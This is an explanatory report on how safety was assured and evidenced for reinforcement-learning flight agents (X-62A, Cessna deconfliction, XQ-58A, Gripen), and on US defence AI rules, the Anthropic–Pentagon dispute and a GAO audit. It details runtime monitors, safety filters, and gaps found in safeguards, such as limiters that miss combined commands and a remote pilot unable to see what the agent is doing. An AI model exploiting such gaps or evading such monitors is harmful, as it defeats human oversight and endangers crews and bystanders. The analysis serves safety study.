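DARPA also paid for a neural network that steers an aircraft around another one and back to its route. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) trained the network by RL on about a million encounters in a two-dimensional simulator. They limited the simulated aircraft to turns of 3 degrees per second, although the Cessna Caravan that would carry the network could manage 5. At 100 m/s, the simulated aircraft has a turning radius of 1.9 km and the Cessna 1.1 km, so the Cessna should be able to follow any turn the network plans.

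The software ran the network's policy forward in the simulator and produced 20 waypoints, 20 seconds apart, for the Cessna's existing controller to follow. It used waypoints because connecting the network's output directly to the flight controller caused oscillations. Other software could also check the whole path before the aircraft flew it.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the intruder and returned to its route 98% of the time. Most failures began with the intruder already too close. The simulation assumed the intruder never reacted and the network had perfect information about both aircraft. Even so, Osipychev and colleagues considered the failure rate too high for the network to work alone.

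The aerospace company Collins supplied the run-time assurance. Slides by its engineer Darren Cofer, Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, show how the parts fit together:

1. A detection system receives the intruder's broadcast position and raises an alert.
2. The neural network and a separate backup planner each propose a path.
3. A monitor predicts where both aircraft will go and assesses whether they will stay well clear of each other.
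4. A selector chooses which of the two plans the aircraft will fly.

This is the Simplex design applied to whole paths instead of single commands. The scenarios on the slides include encounters from various directions, a moving storm and a deliberately defective network. The defective network is the most useful test of the monitor, because testing it only on good plans gives no evidence that it would reject a bad one.

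The live demonstration took place in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington State, with a second aircraft as the intruder. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data for a separate paper, and Cofer's slides don't give the number of encounters or the distances between the aircraft. The 98% figure describes the network alone in simulation, not the flights or the network and monitor together.

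Cofer also reports a mathematical analysis of the network, which confirmed that the network always turns away when both aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. The analysis also found that the network does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, which Cofer labels "unintended behavior". Because the analysis covers every input in the range it examines, it can find such cases that a large batch of random encounters could miss.

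### From simulated dogfights to a fighter jet

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019 to build pilots' trust in AI. It chose the dogfight, a fight between aircraft within sight of each other, as the test problem. In August 2020 several teams entered AI agents (trained policies and the software around them) in a contest between simulated F-16s. The winning agent then beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, a 2021 paper, describes one contestant that switched between several policies, each trained by RL for a different part of the fight.

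The next step was the X-62A (VISTA), a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School can program to handle like other aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. Four teams loaded their agents onto the aircraft, which fought simulated adversaries with simulated weapons while a safety pilot sat on board. DARPA had planned to start with smaller aircraft but skipped that stage.

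Moving from simulation to live flight exposed gaps in the agents' training. They had learned from billions of simulated fights with no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The agents had no reason to avoid pulling too hard in a simulated aircraft that could not break, so the developers added structural limits before the live flights. During early flights, pilots also found that one agent closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Its developer tied the closing speed to the distance from the target and retrained the agent, according to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*.

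The official announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that all 21 took place before the dogfights with human pilots, but the Defense Department's dates include the month of those dogfights. The X-62A first flew defensively against a crewed F-16, then offensively, and finally nose to nose.

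### What "safe" covered

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes the Defense Department's two-part list of requirements. The safety requirements were to stay within the flight envelope and avoid hitting the ground or another aircraft. The "ethical requirements" were to follow combat training rules, respect weapons engagement zones and keep a clear avenue of fire.

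The second list covers more than protecting the aircraft, unlike most definitions in published papers. Its rule requiring a clear avenue of fire could protect a bystander or a friendly pilot. But the weapons were simulated, so the flights tested whether an agent followed the rule in an exercise, not whether the rule would protect anyone during live fire.

Kohler reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. The announcement does not give the minimum distance or altitude the rules required, so a reader cannot tell how much margin remained.

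The agents had two further safeguards. A system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits on the aircraft, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. The pilots on board could also disengage the AI independently, though Defense News (2024) reported that they never had to take over.

Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said there were no violations of the training rules, according to The Debrief. He also said the aircraft's safety features let the team take greater technical risks. Kohler did not state in the announcement how often the safety trips disengaged an agent. The frequency matters because a policy can look safe when something else corrects its mistakes, as happened when Hamilton and colleagues ran a simulated spacecraft with a filter on.

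Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told reporters that the purpose was to show that the team could test AI agents safely in air combat. The flights are reasonable evidence for that claim, which covers the aircraft, crew and agent together, but much weaker evidence about how safe an agent would be without its safeguards. Officials classified the outcome of the dogfights, so the public cannot compare safety with performance. Valpiani said in The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* that neither civil nor military aviation had a way to certify machine-learning agents for flight-critical systems.

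### What 21 clean flights prove

Suppose every flight has the same probability p of a violation, and the flights are independent. The chance of 21 flights without one is (1 − p)²¹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 0.133

A record of 21 flights without a violation is consistent with a violation rate of up to about 13% per flight. An agent that broke a rule on one flight in 20, on average, would still have had a 34% chance of finishing all 21 without a violation.

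| Flights without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate per flight |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 21 | 13% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation favors ACE because the flights did not all test the same software. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code in total. If the final version made only three of the flights, its clean record would support a bound of 63%. Counting engagements instead of flights would enlarge the sample, but engagements on the same day are not independent because they share software, weather and crew.

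Nobody would let a crew fly based on such a bound alone, so the case for letting them fly depends on the safeguards. If an agent would break a limit on 13% of flights, and the safeguards failed to correct one in every 1,000 of those violations, about one flight in 7,500 would have an uncorrected violation. The one-in-1,000 failure rate is only illustrative, and 21 flights are far too few to measure the real rate. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the agent and its safeguards fail independently. A faulty altitude sensor could cause both to fail, and a pilot with 1.1 seconds to act might respond too late.

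### Attacking the safeguards

Trying to defeat a safeguard tests it much harder than ordinary flying does. In September 2024 the X-62A flew with Guardrails, a safety filter based on control barrier functions. A human pilot, not an AI agent, gave the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) believe this was the first use of such a filter on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work.

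Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of up to 180 degrees:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards forbidden airspace and the backup commands 10 degrees per second away from it, the weighted commands cancel out when λ is 0.8, and the aircraft does not roll.

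The tests covered 14 scenarios in five flights. In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700. In other tests, the pilot flew towards a boundary on the map, sometimes while descending towards the floor. The filter kept the aircraft within the altitude limits and the boundary each time.

The filter capped the commanded g-force, the load that a hard turn or climb puts on the aircraft and crew, at 4g, but the measured load exceeded that limit by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues explain that the real actuators behave in a more complicated way than their model assumed, and they propose a larger margin or a better model. They still count all 14 tests as successes, which is fair if the limit was there to keep the pilot from losing consciousness, but not if every overshoot counts as a violation.

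In flight, the aircraft also bounced gently near the altitude limits as control shifted between the pilot and the filter, and in some tests it lost speed rapidly. The filter had no limits on pitch or angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), and Singletary and colleagues suggest adding both.

A hostile pilot is a more demanding test than a cooperative agent, although an RL policy might find combinations of commands that a pilot would not think of. In July 2023, agents trained by RL flew the XQ-58A, a large drone with nobody on board to take over. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports a hazard analysis that the test team carried out beforehand, using the method that Hobbs and colleagues applied to their hypothetical formation flight. The analysts assumed that the AI could do anything at any time and asked whether the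 safeguards would be enough.

The safeguards came in three groups. The drone limited the agent's commands and switched it off outside set speeds and altitudes. The agent had trained to stay within limits and could disable itself. A remote pilot could also disable it, following agreed procedures. The analysis found several gaps:

- The command limiters capped each command separately, so they would not stop a dangerous combination or a growing oscillation.
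- Engineers could not easily change the limits for automatic shutdown, so they could not test it without taking the drone to the real limits.
- The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the agent was doing. "Autonomy mode" did not always mean that the agent was in control.

Bowers and Thomas call the arrangement "effective but imperfect". The drone's design was already fixed, so the team had to address some of the gaps through test procedures, which they describe as heavy-handed.

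### Live sensors and missile evasion

In a 2025 paper, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, an Air Force test pilot complained that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors or face uncooperative adversaries.

The Air Force addressed part of the sensor problem in April 2026, when an agent in its HAVE HEAT project used live infrared sensor data to intercept a real T-38 jet. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights and notes that earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) calls the intercepts successful. Neither account gives the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from them. Completing an intercept also doesn't show that the agent kept a safe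 distance, only that it can do its job.

A parallel project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested "enhanced safety rules" for keeping an autonomous aircraft within limits its users set. Kohler describes this aim in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but gives no results for the rules. The X-62's next upgrade will add a radar, more computing power and data links to other aircraft.

An earlier project, HAVE REMY, trained an agent to evade missiles. The agent practised in billions of simulated missions, and students at the Test Pilot School then flew it on the X-62A. The Aviationist (2026) quotes Lockheed Martin's figure of more than 100 test points, but says it is unclear whether the team repeatedly retrained the agent between flights or completed a single cycle of development, training and flight. Missile evasion is safety in Fu and Yang's sense of survival against an enemy. The manoeuvres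 strain the aircraft and its crew, so the test also needed safety in the ordinary sense, and pilots on board could disengage the agent. Lockheed Martin did not specify who would be safer when it said that such tests would make future missions "safer, more effective and decisively dominant".

### Trials in Sweden and China

In 2025, the Swedish fighter manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, in its Gripen E fighter. Helsing says it trained Centaur with RL, according to GovConExec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet*. Centaur flew three times over the Baltic Sea between 28 May and 3 June and practised combat beyond visual range. On the third flight it faced a real Gripen D, as Breaking Defense reported, and the team varied speeds, angles and starting positions.

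The companies disclosed little about safety. A safety pilot could take control. Saab's press release, published in Joint Forces News' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), praised the aircraft's ability to update software "without disregarding safety requirements" but did not list those requirements in its account of the flights. Saab said that Centaur cued the pilot to fire, which leaves the decision with the pilot. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says that Centaur "issued fire commands", which could suggest that the agent made the decision. Three flights without a violation, if that is what happened, would support only the 63% bound.

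Saab also said it could fly the agent without being restricted to experimental aircraft or limited test ranges. This makes the trial more realistic than one on the X-62A, but it also makes the Gripen's built-in protections more important. The companies' general assurances are not evidence of how well those protections work with an agent in control.

There is even less public evidence from China. The War Zone reported in 2024 that the Chinese military was said to be working on projects much like ACE. Reports of a Chinese trial that set AI against human-piloted drones also suggest this. If both aircraft were uncrewed, a collision would have put fewer people at risk than one between the X-62A and an F-16, and the team could have accepted more failures. Comparing the trial with ACE would require knowing the number of flights, the limits on the AI and how operators could stop it, not just whether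 the AI won.

### Weapons, enemies, bystanders and data

Flight tests deserve more weight than simulations as evidence of how the machine behaves. They exposed the Guardrails model's error about actuators and the agent's overly aggressive approach to a gunshot. But ACE's agents fired simulated weapons, and according to Saab, Centaur only advised the pilot to shoot. Neither programme tested what happens after an agent releases a real weapon at the wrong target.

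The tests also had no hostile opponents. The F-16 pilots in ACE made their own decisions, which no simulation fully reproduces, but they were there to run a safe test. The T-38 in HAVE HEAT was a target for the agent to reach. A real enemy could jam the sensors, send false signals or exploit patterns in the agent's behavior.

The reported combat tests took place away from civilians, so the agents had little chance to harm a bystander. A clean record there cannot be used to estimate how often an agent would mistake an airliner for an enemy. By contrast, the purpose of the Cessna trial was to avoid other traffic, but its network received the intruder's position and did not have to identify the intruder.

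Most of the results also come from the organisations that built or tested the systems. Singletary and colleagues published the most useful record, which graphs what the pilot ordered, what the filter commanded and what the aircraft did. Singletary also runs a company that sells this kind of technology, but the overshoots are visible in the graphs. ACE published no comparable record with its announcement. To check its claim of no violations, an outside analyst would need the limits in force, the software version on each flight and a log of every time a pilot or safety trip disengaged an agent.

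## Official rules and audits: what defence ministries call safe and reliable

Defence ministries have written rules for deciding whether the evidence from simulations and test flights is good enough to put an autonomous system into service. The American rules are among the most detailed available to the public, and in 2026 the US government ordered changes to them so that AI would reach its forces faster. The rules use engineering terms such as "reliable", "robust" and "controllable", but rarely quantify them.

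### "Reliable" and "governable"

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two are the closest to safety. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, repeats all five and applies them to weapons.

To be reliable, an AI system must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as the system is in service. Engineers usually define reliability as a probability, such as reaching the target in 99 flights out of 100. The principle requires testing but sets no pass mark. It also covers both effectiveness and safety, so a missile that misses its target and a missile that explodes in storage would both count as unreliable.

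To be governable, a system must fulfil its intended function, and people must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences and switch the system off if it behaves in unintended ways. The principle therefore offers little protection when the system does what the user wants but the user wants the wrong thing. NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions a mistaken American strike on a girls' school in Iran that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. A weapon that flew exactly to the school's coordinates would have behaved as intended.

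A separate requirement in the directive, that people who use autonomous weapons follow the law of war, covers part of this gap. A bill published by the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would write a version of "governable" into law with one addition: people would have to be able to switch off systems that show "unintended or illegal behavior".

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might exercise this judgement by choosing the area, time and type of target before launching the weapon, since the directive does not require a person to approve each target.

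Officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", a phrase that usually means a person makes each decision to fire. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as a machine that can fire without a person making each decision.

"Appropriate" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the United States described the vagueness as deliberate in a 2016 statement to the United Nations, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. The article gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Nobody can tell from the directive whether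 the drones may now search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the formation. A safety filter could keep the drones inside the area, but someone would still have to decide which tanks the commander had selected.

Testing has to give "sufficient confidence" on three points:

- The weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures.
- It completes an attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it can't, it stops or asks an operator for more input.
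- It is robust enough to minimise both the probability and the consequences of failures.

The first point is more demanding than the X-62A tests, in which the opponents were colleagues flying by agreed rules. But the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. It assigns one senior official to oversee research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets no thresholds itself. The X-62A made 21 flights without a violation, and an official could accept or reject that record as sufficient evidence and comply with the directive either way.

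If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, the weapon must be tested again (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Engineers on the air-combat programme ACE reprogrammed their agents almost daily, which is too often for any operational test to keep up, so they would have to freeze a version before testing it for service. A verified safety filter could stay the same through retraining, but it would not show that the new policy picks the right targets.

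### Reviews, exemptions and research

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

The review has wide exemptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. It also does not apply to supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. Officials can waive the review for urgent military need (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In 2019 a department spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon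 reviews* (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review or would do so. The public therefore cannot tell how often the published procedure has stopped or changed a weapon.

The directive does not cover much of the research described in the earlier sections. It excludes unarmed platforms, which would include the docking spacecraft and an unarmed reconnaissance drone. It also excludes laboratory-stage science and technology, as Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense. A university group with an air force grant can therefore call its policy "safe" without meeting any of the directive's requirements. They begin to apply when the department turns the research into a weapon, perhaps years later and with different engineers.

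*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that programs that combine sensor data and choose targets should count as weapon systems in their own right. The current text may require three senior officials to approve a drone that picks its own target, but may not require any of that approval for a program that recommends a thousand targets to human operators.

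### The 2026 strategy and the order to rewrite the directive

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to make the armed forces "AI-first". The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, uses the term "Responsible AI" for its efforts to make AI safe and trustworthy. Under the strategy, these efforts are to use models free of any supplier's usage rules that might limit lawful military applications, according to a later federal audit, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. This adds a condition about suppliers' restrictions to the 2020 principles, in which "responsible" meant that the department's staff would use judgement and care.

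President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 went further. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system that American forces depend on. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but does not include "safe" in that list. The order defines all four words, but each definition leaves something for others to decide.

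| Word | What the order means by it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | The system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | How rare failures must be |
| Robust | It keeps up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for | What level is enough |
| Controllable | People can monitor its operation and results and correct them | Who, and how quickly |
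| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Whose objectives |

The requirement to be "robust" is broader than the 2020 principle, which covered only a system's defined uses. "Steerable" is close to alignment with the user's intentions, and the order's repeated references to the chain of command leave little doubt that the user is the military. The order's opening says that AI can enable precise operations that minimise harm to civilians, but none of the four definitions mentions civilians.

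The 90 days ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December, no public report of a new directive had appeared. The department may be late, or it may have finished the directive without announcing it. It has to notify Congress within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, so a notification could also show that the directive has changed. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best guide to the rules. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported in March that the January strategy had "apparently" removed the human-judgement requirement, but the June order and the official who spoke to NOTUS both treated the directive as still in force.

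The order does not tell the department to drop human judgement, testing or senior review, but Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rushed revision could shorten testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Allies might then refuse to let the United States use their bases or airspace, and an enemy who knew this might try to trick a badly tested weapon into causing such an incident. Horowitz was less concerned because he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work, but he wanted Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into law.

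A Senate committee's defence bill would set requirements for human judgement, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These include supervision by an operator, a way to intervene or stop the system, a fail-safe that returns it to manual control, and records of how it selected targets. An inspector could check for each of these without having to decide what "appropriate" means.

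Meanwhile, the department is building an organisation to field drones in large numbers. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the new command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027. Its stated mission includes building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and at scale.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

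The clause about suppliers followed a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had sold its models to the Pentagon with restrictions on their use. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded terms that allowed "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions, one on fully autonomous weapons and one on mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth ordered that the company be labelled a "supply chain risk". OpenAI, a competitor, soon signed an agreement that accepted that requirement, according to Human Rights Watch. Anthropic challenged the label in court, and on 13 October it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its case.

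Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not dependable enough to select and attack targets alone, and that selling them for that use would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He did not reject autonomous weapons permanently.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what soldiers may do and that elected leaders and officers answer for their decisions, while a private company answers to neither voters nor the chain of command. The official quoted by NOTUS put responsibility on the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". A supplier with its own rules might refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation. A system that a company can withhold is unsafe, in a fairly ordinary sense, for the troops who rely on it.

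Both arguments have weak points. Anthropic cannot see most classified operations, and its restrictions could change with its management or its finances. If every supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might have to work under five sets of limits. The Pentagon's position relies on legality to settle questions of reliability, which the law was not designed to do. The law of war forbids indiscriminate weapons and requires precautions, so a wildly unreliable weapon could be illegal, but the law sets no maximum error rate for target-recognition networks. A lawful use can still be a bad idea with a particular model, and the developer may be the first to know this because it has seen the model fail in its own tests.

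The dispute also combined two kinds of control that engineers could separate. A remote switch lets a company turn a system off during a battle, while a contract restriction agreed before the sale does not. The June order is aimed at remote switches, since it bans any company's ability to block or degrade a system that forces depend on. A model trained to refuse some requests falls between the two. It resembles a safety filter with limits set by the supplier, which the buyer may not be able to see or change. In the spacecraft experiments, an operator could switch some limits off at the control screen. The Pentagon wants the same authority over its language models, but Anthropic wanted two limits to stay on.

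### The audit of October 2026

If the department sets its own limits, its ability to check them matters more. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published its review of Responsible AI on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten parts of the department: the five military services, the commands for special operations and cyber warfare, two intelligence agencies (one specialising in maps and satellite images) and the agency that counters weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one use of AI. These included automatic target recognition and software agents. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) also mentions a system for seeing through camouflage.

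EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main counts:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Did any requirement for the system match the department's Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will its outputs be monitored continuously in use? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Has your office identified operational risks? | Six said yes, four said no |
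| Has your organisation set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | Nine had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | Seven had |

The tenets in the first row are six areas of work, set out in a 2021 memorandum, through which the department is supposed to put its five ethical principles into effect. One tenet is governance, and every organisation had taken at least one step towards it. An answer of "none" means that the office could not point to any requirement for that system that corresponded to the department's plan for making AI responsible. The system may still be reliable and may have been tested.

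The three "don't know" answers may be more worrying. Monitoring would let users notice when a change in the weather, the sensors or the enemy's tactics had made a system fail. The 2020 principle of reliability requires testing and assurance throughout a system's life. An office that does not know whether anyone will monitor its system's outputs cannot know whether the system will meet that principle in future.

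GAO also looked at the people responsible for oversight. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an article on a small website, quotes the audit's findings at length. The council that coordinates Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because its members had other priorities. Officials from four organisations said they ran into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, and the auditors thought it could stop meeting again. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent said that companies did not disclose enough about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models. That complaint bears on the dispute with Anthropic, because a buyer that wants to set the limits alone needs to know how the model fails.

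Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised jobs by February 2026. The ten jobs include one for an AI ethicist. Officials thought the office was unlikely to hire while the department was reorganising it. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were unfinished.

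GAO recommended that the department write a charter for the council and deal with the office's staffing needs. The department agreed to both by email. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI staffing and collaboration. Neither new recommendation concerns a particular weapon or a testing standard.

Ten answers cannot show how common these problems are, and GAO does not claim they do. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real number was higher, so the survey covered under 3% of them. Four out of ten in a random sample would be consistent with anything from about 12% to 74% of all uses, at 95% confidence, and the uncertainty here is greater because the ten were not a random sample.

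The offices were also reporting on themselves. An office that wants to look careful has a reason to give favourable answers, so the unfavourable ones are more convincing. The seven offices that promised continuous monitoring may not carry it out. None of the answers measures how often a system fails or whom it harms. The survey ended in August 2025, five months before the new strategy, so it can't show whether the push for speed has made oversight worse. But the answers from the department's own staff do show that oversight was thin before the push began.

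### Do the new words lower the old standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, think the language of "AI safety" has weakened standards. Their paper *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) starts from risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society will accept from a technology. Cold War analysts developed such thresholds for nuclear systems, and engineers now judge other dangerous machines against them. Governments have not agreed on thresholds for AI. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled the gap with their own vaguer terms and tests, influenced by talk of an arms race and speculation about human extinction. They call this "safety revisionism". General-purpose models can then enter military service after passing tests that would not satisfy the older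 standards.

Directive 3000.09 refers designers to Military Standard 882E, the department's long-standing method for system safety, which sorts hazards by severity and probability. In its suggested scale, a hazard is "frequent" if it has at least a one-in-ten chance of occurring during an item's life, and "improbable" if the chance is less than one in a million. Even an improbable hazard is a medium risk if it could kill someone, and an official must formally accept that risk.

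Suppose a language model answers 98% of the questions in a safety test correctly, which would be a good score on many AI benchmarks. If the model gave 100 answers in service with the same error rate, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. If any error could lead to a death, the hazard would be well inside the standard's "frequent" category. The model would therefore pass the benchmark but fall far short of the standard, even though both are described as measures of safety.

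Khlaaf and West conclude that general-purpose models in defence should meet the same assurance requirements as other safety-critical parts. This is persuasive as a rule about evidence, but their claim about the cause is harder to establish, because military officials had reasons to want AI quickly before anyone spoke to them about extinction. The directive also still cites the old standard, so the new vocabulary has not replaced it on paper. The standard could still lose force because the directive covers only weapons, while language models mostly help staff to sort intelligence and propose targets. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign in Iran.

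Critics of Khlaaf and West would stress that the old, strict thresholds, if applied literally, would keep large neural networks out of every dangerous job, including jobs in which people make more mistakes than the networks do. Nobody yet knows how to certify such a network to one failure in a million.

The main reply is that delay kills people too. Supporters of the June order say that rivals are fielding autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight, and that American troops will face these weapons whether or not their own systems are ready. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated in six months. On this view, a safety analysis should count slow approval among the hazards.

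The point is sound, but it strengthens the case for measurement. Suppose fielding a missile-defence system six months early would save 60 soldiers, but skipping some tests to do so leaves a 10% chance of a hidden defect that would kill 300 people. The expected loss from the defect is 30 lives, so early fielding looks better. If the chance is 25%, the expected loss rises to 75 and waiting looks better. The department would need tests to know which probability is right. The calculation also leaves out who dies, since the 60 are American soldiers and the 300 might be airline passengers.

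The department's own 2022 plan argued that Responsible AI would speed adoption, since troops are slow to use systems they do not trust. The June order itself calls for a national-security test range for AI and for standard testing methods within 120 days. If these give the department faster tests, it can field systems sooner without accepting more risk, provided it waits until the tests exist.

### Britain and NATO

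Britain's rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, it calls for "appropriate human oversight", while the ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through involvement suited to the context. Britain's ethical principles also require officials to consider a system's good and bad effects on people throughout its life. The principles therefore cover bystanders, whom the American terms "reliable" and "governable" do not mention.

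NATO adopted its AI principles in 2021 and revised its AI strategy in 2024. Its definition of "reliable" is almost a copy of the American one, but it lists robustness instead of effectiveness, alongside safety and security, as a property to be tested. This substitution removes mission success, at least as a separate item. The NATO definition also refers to NATO and national certification procedures, but it does not add a numerical threshold, and each member state still does its own certifying.

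### China: "safe, reliable and controllable"

In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to a United Nations conference on conventional weapons, the Chinese government urged countries to make the technology more safe, reliable and controllable. It also asked them to assess risks, keep weapons under human control, reduce civilian casualties and avoid using immature technology where the consequences could be serious. It told major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, which readers in Washington could take as aimed at them. Safe, reliable and controllable are the government's usual terms, and the State Council repeated them in its November 2025 white paper on arms control.

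The Chinese word translated as "safe" here is *anquan*, which also means "secure". "Controllable" can mean that an operator can stop the machine, that the Party's leadership controls the armed forces that use it, or that China does not depend on foreign suppliers for it. The position paper's references to human control suggest the first meaning. The third is close to the American position in the June order, under which a supplier's power to switch off a system counts as a failure of assurance. In both countries, "control" covers the state's control of the technology as well as the operator's control of the machine.

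The two Chinese documents are statements to other governments and recommend what all countries should do. They do not specify who must approve a weapon, what tests it must pass or when it must stop. Directive 3000.09 is vague about how much confidence is enough, but it does specify which officials must approve a weapon. China's armed forces presumably have internal rules for testing weapons, but these are mostly not public. The comparison is therefore between an American regulation and Chinese diplomatic statements, and it cannot show which country tests its weapons more carefully.

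Chinese specialists have been franker in their own journals. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviews 59 articles by military and defence-industry writers from 2020 to 2022. Many of these writers doubted that AI was ready for war. They worried about poor data, inadequate testing and enemy interference, and about asking commanders to trust systems whose reasoning nobody could explain. American officers make much the same complaints. These complaints are mainly about the user's trust. A commander may come to trust a targeting system because it finds enemy vehicles quickly, but that is little evidence of whether people living near the vehicles are safe.

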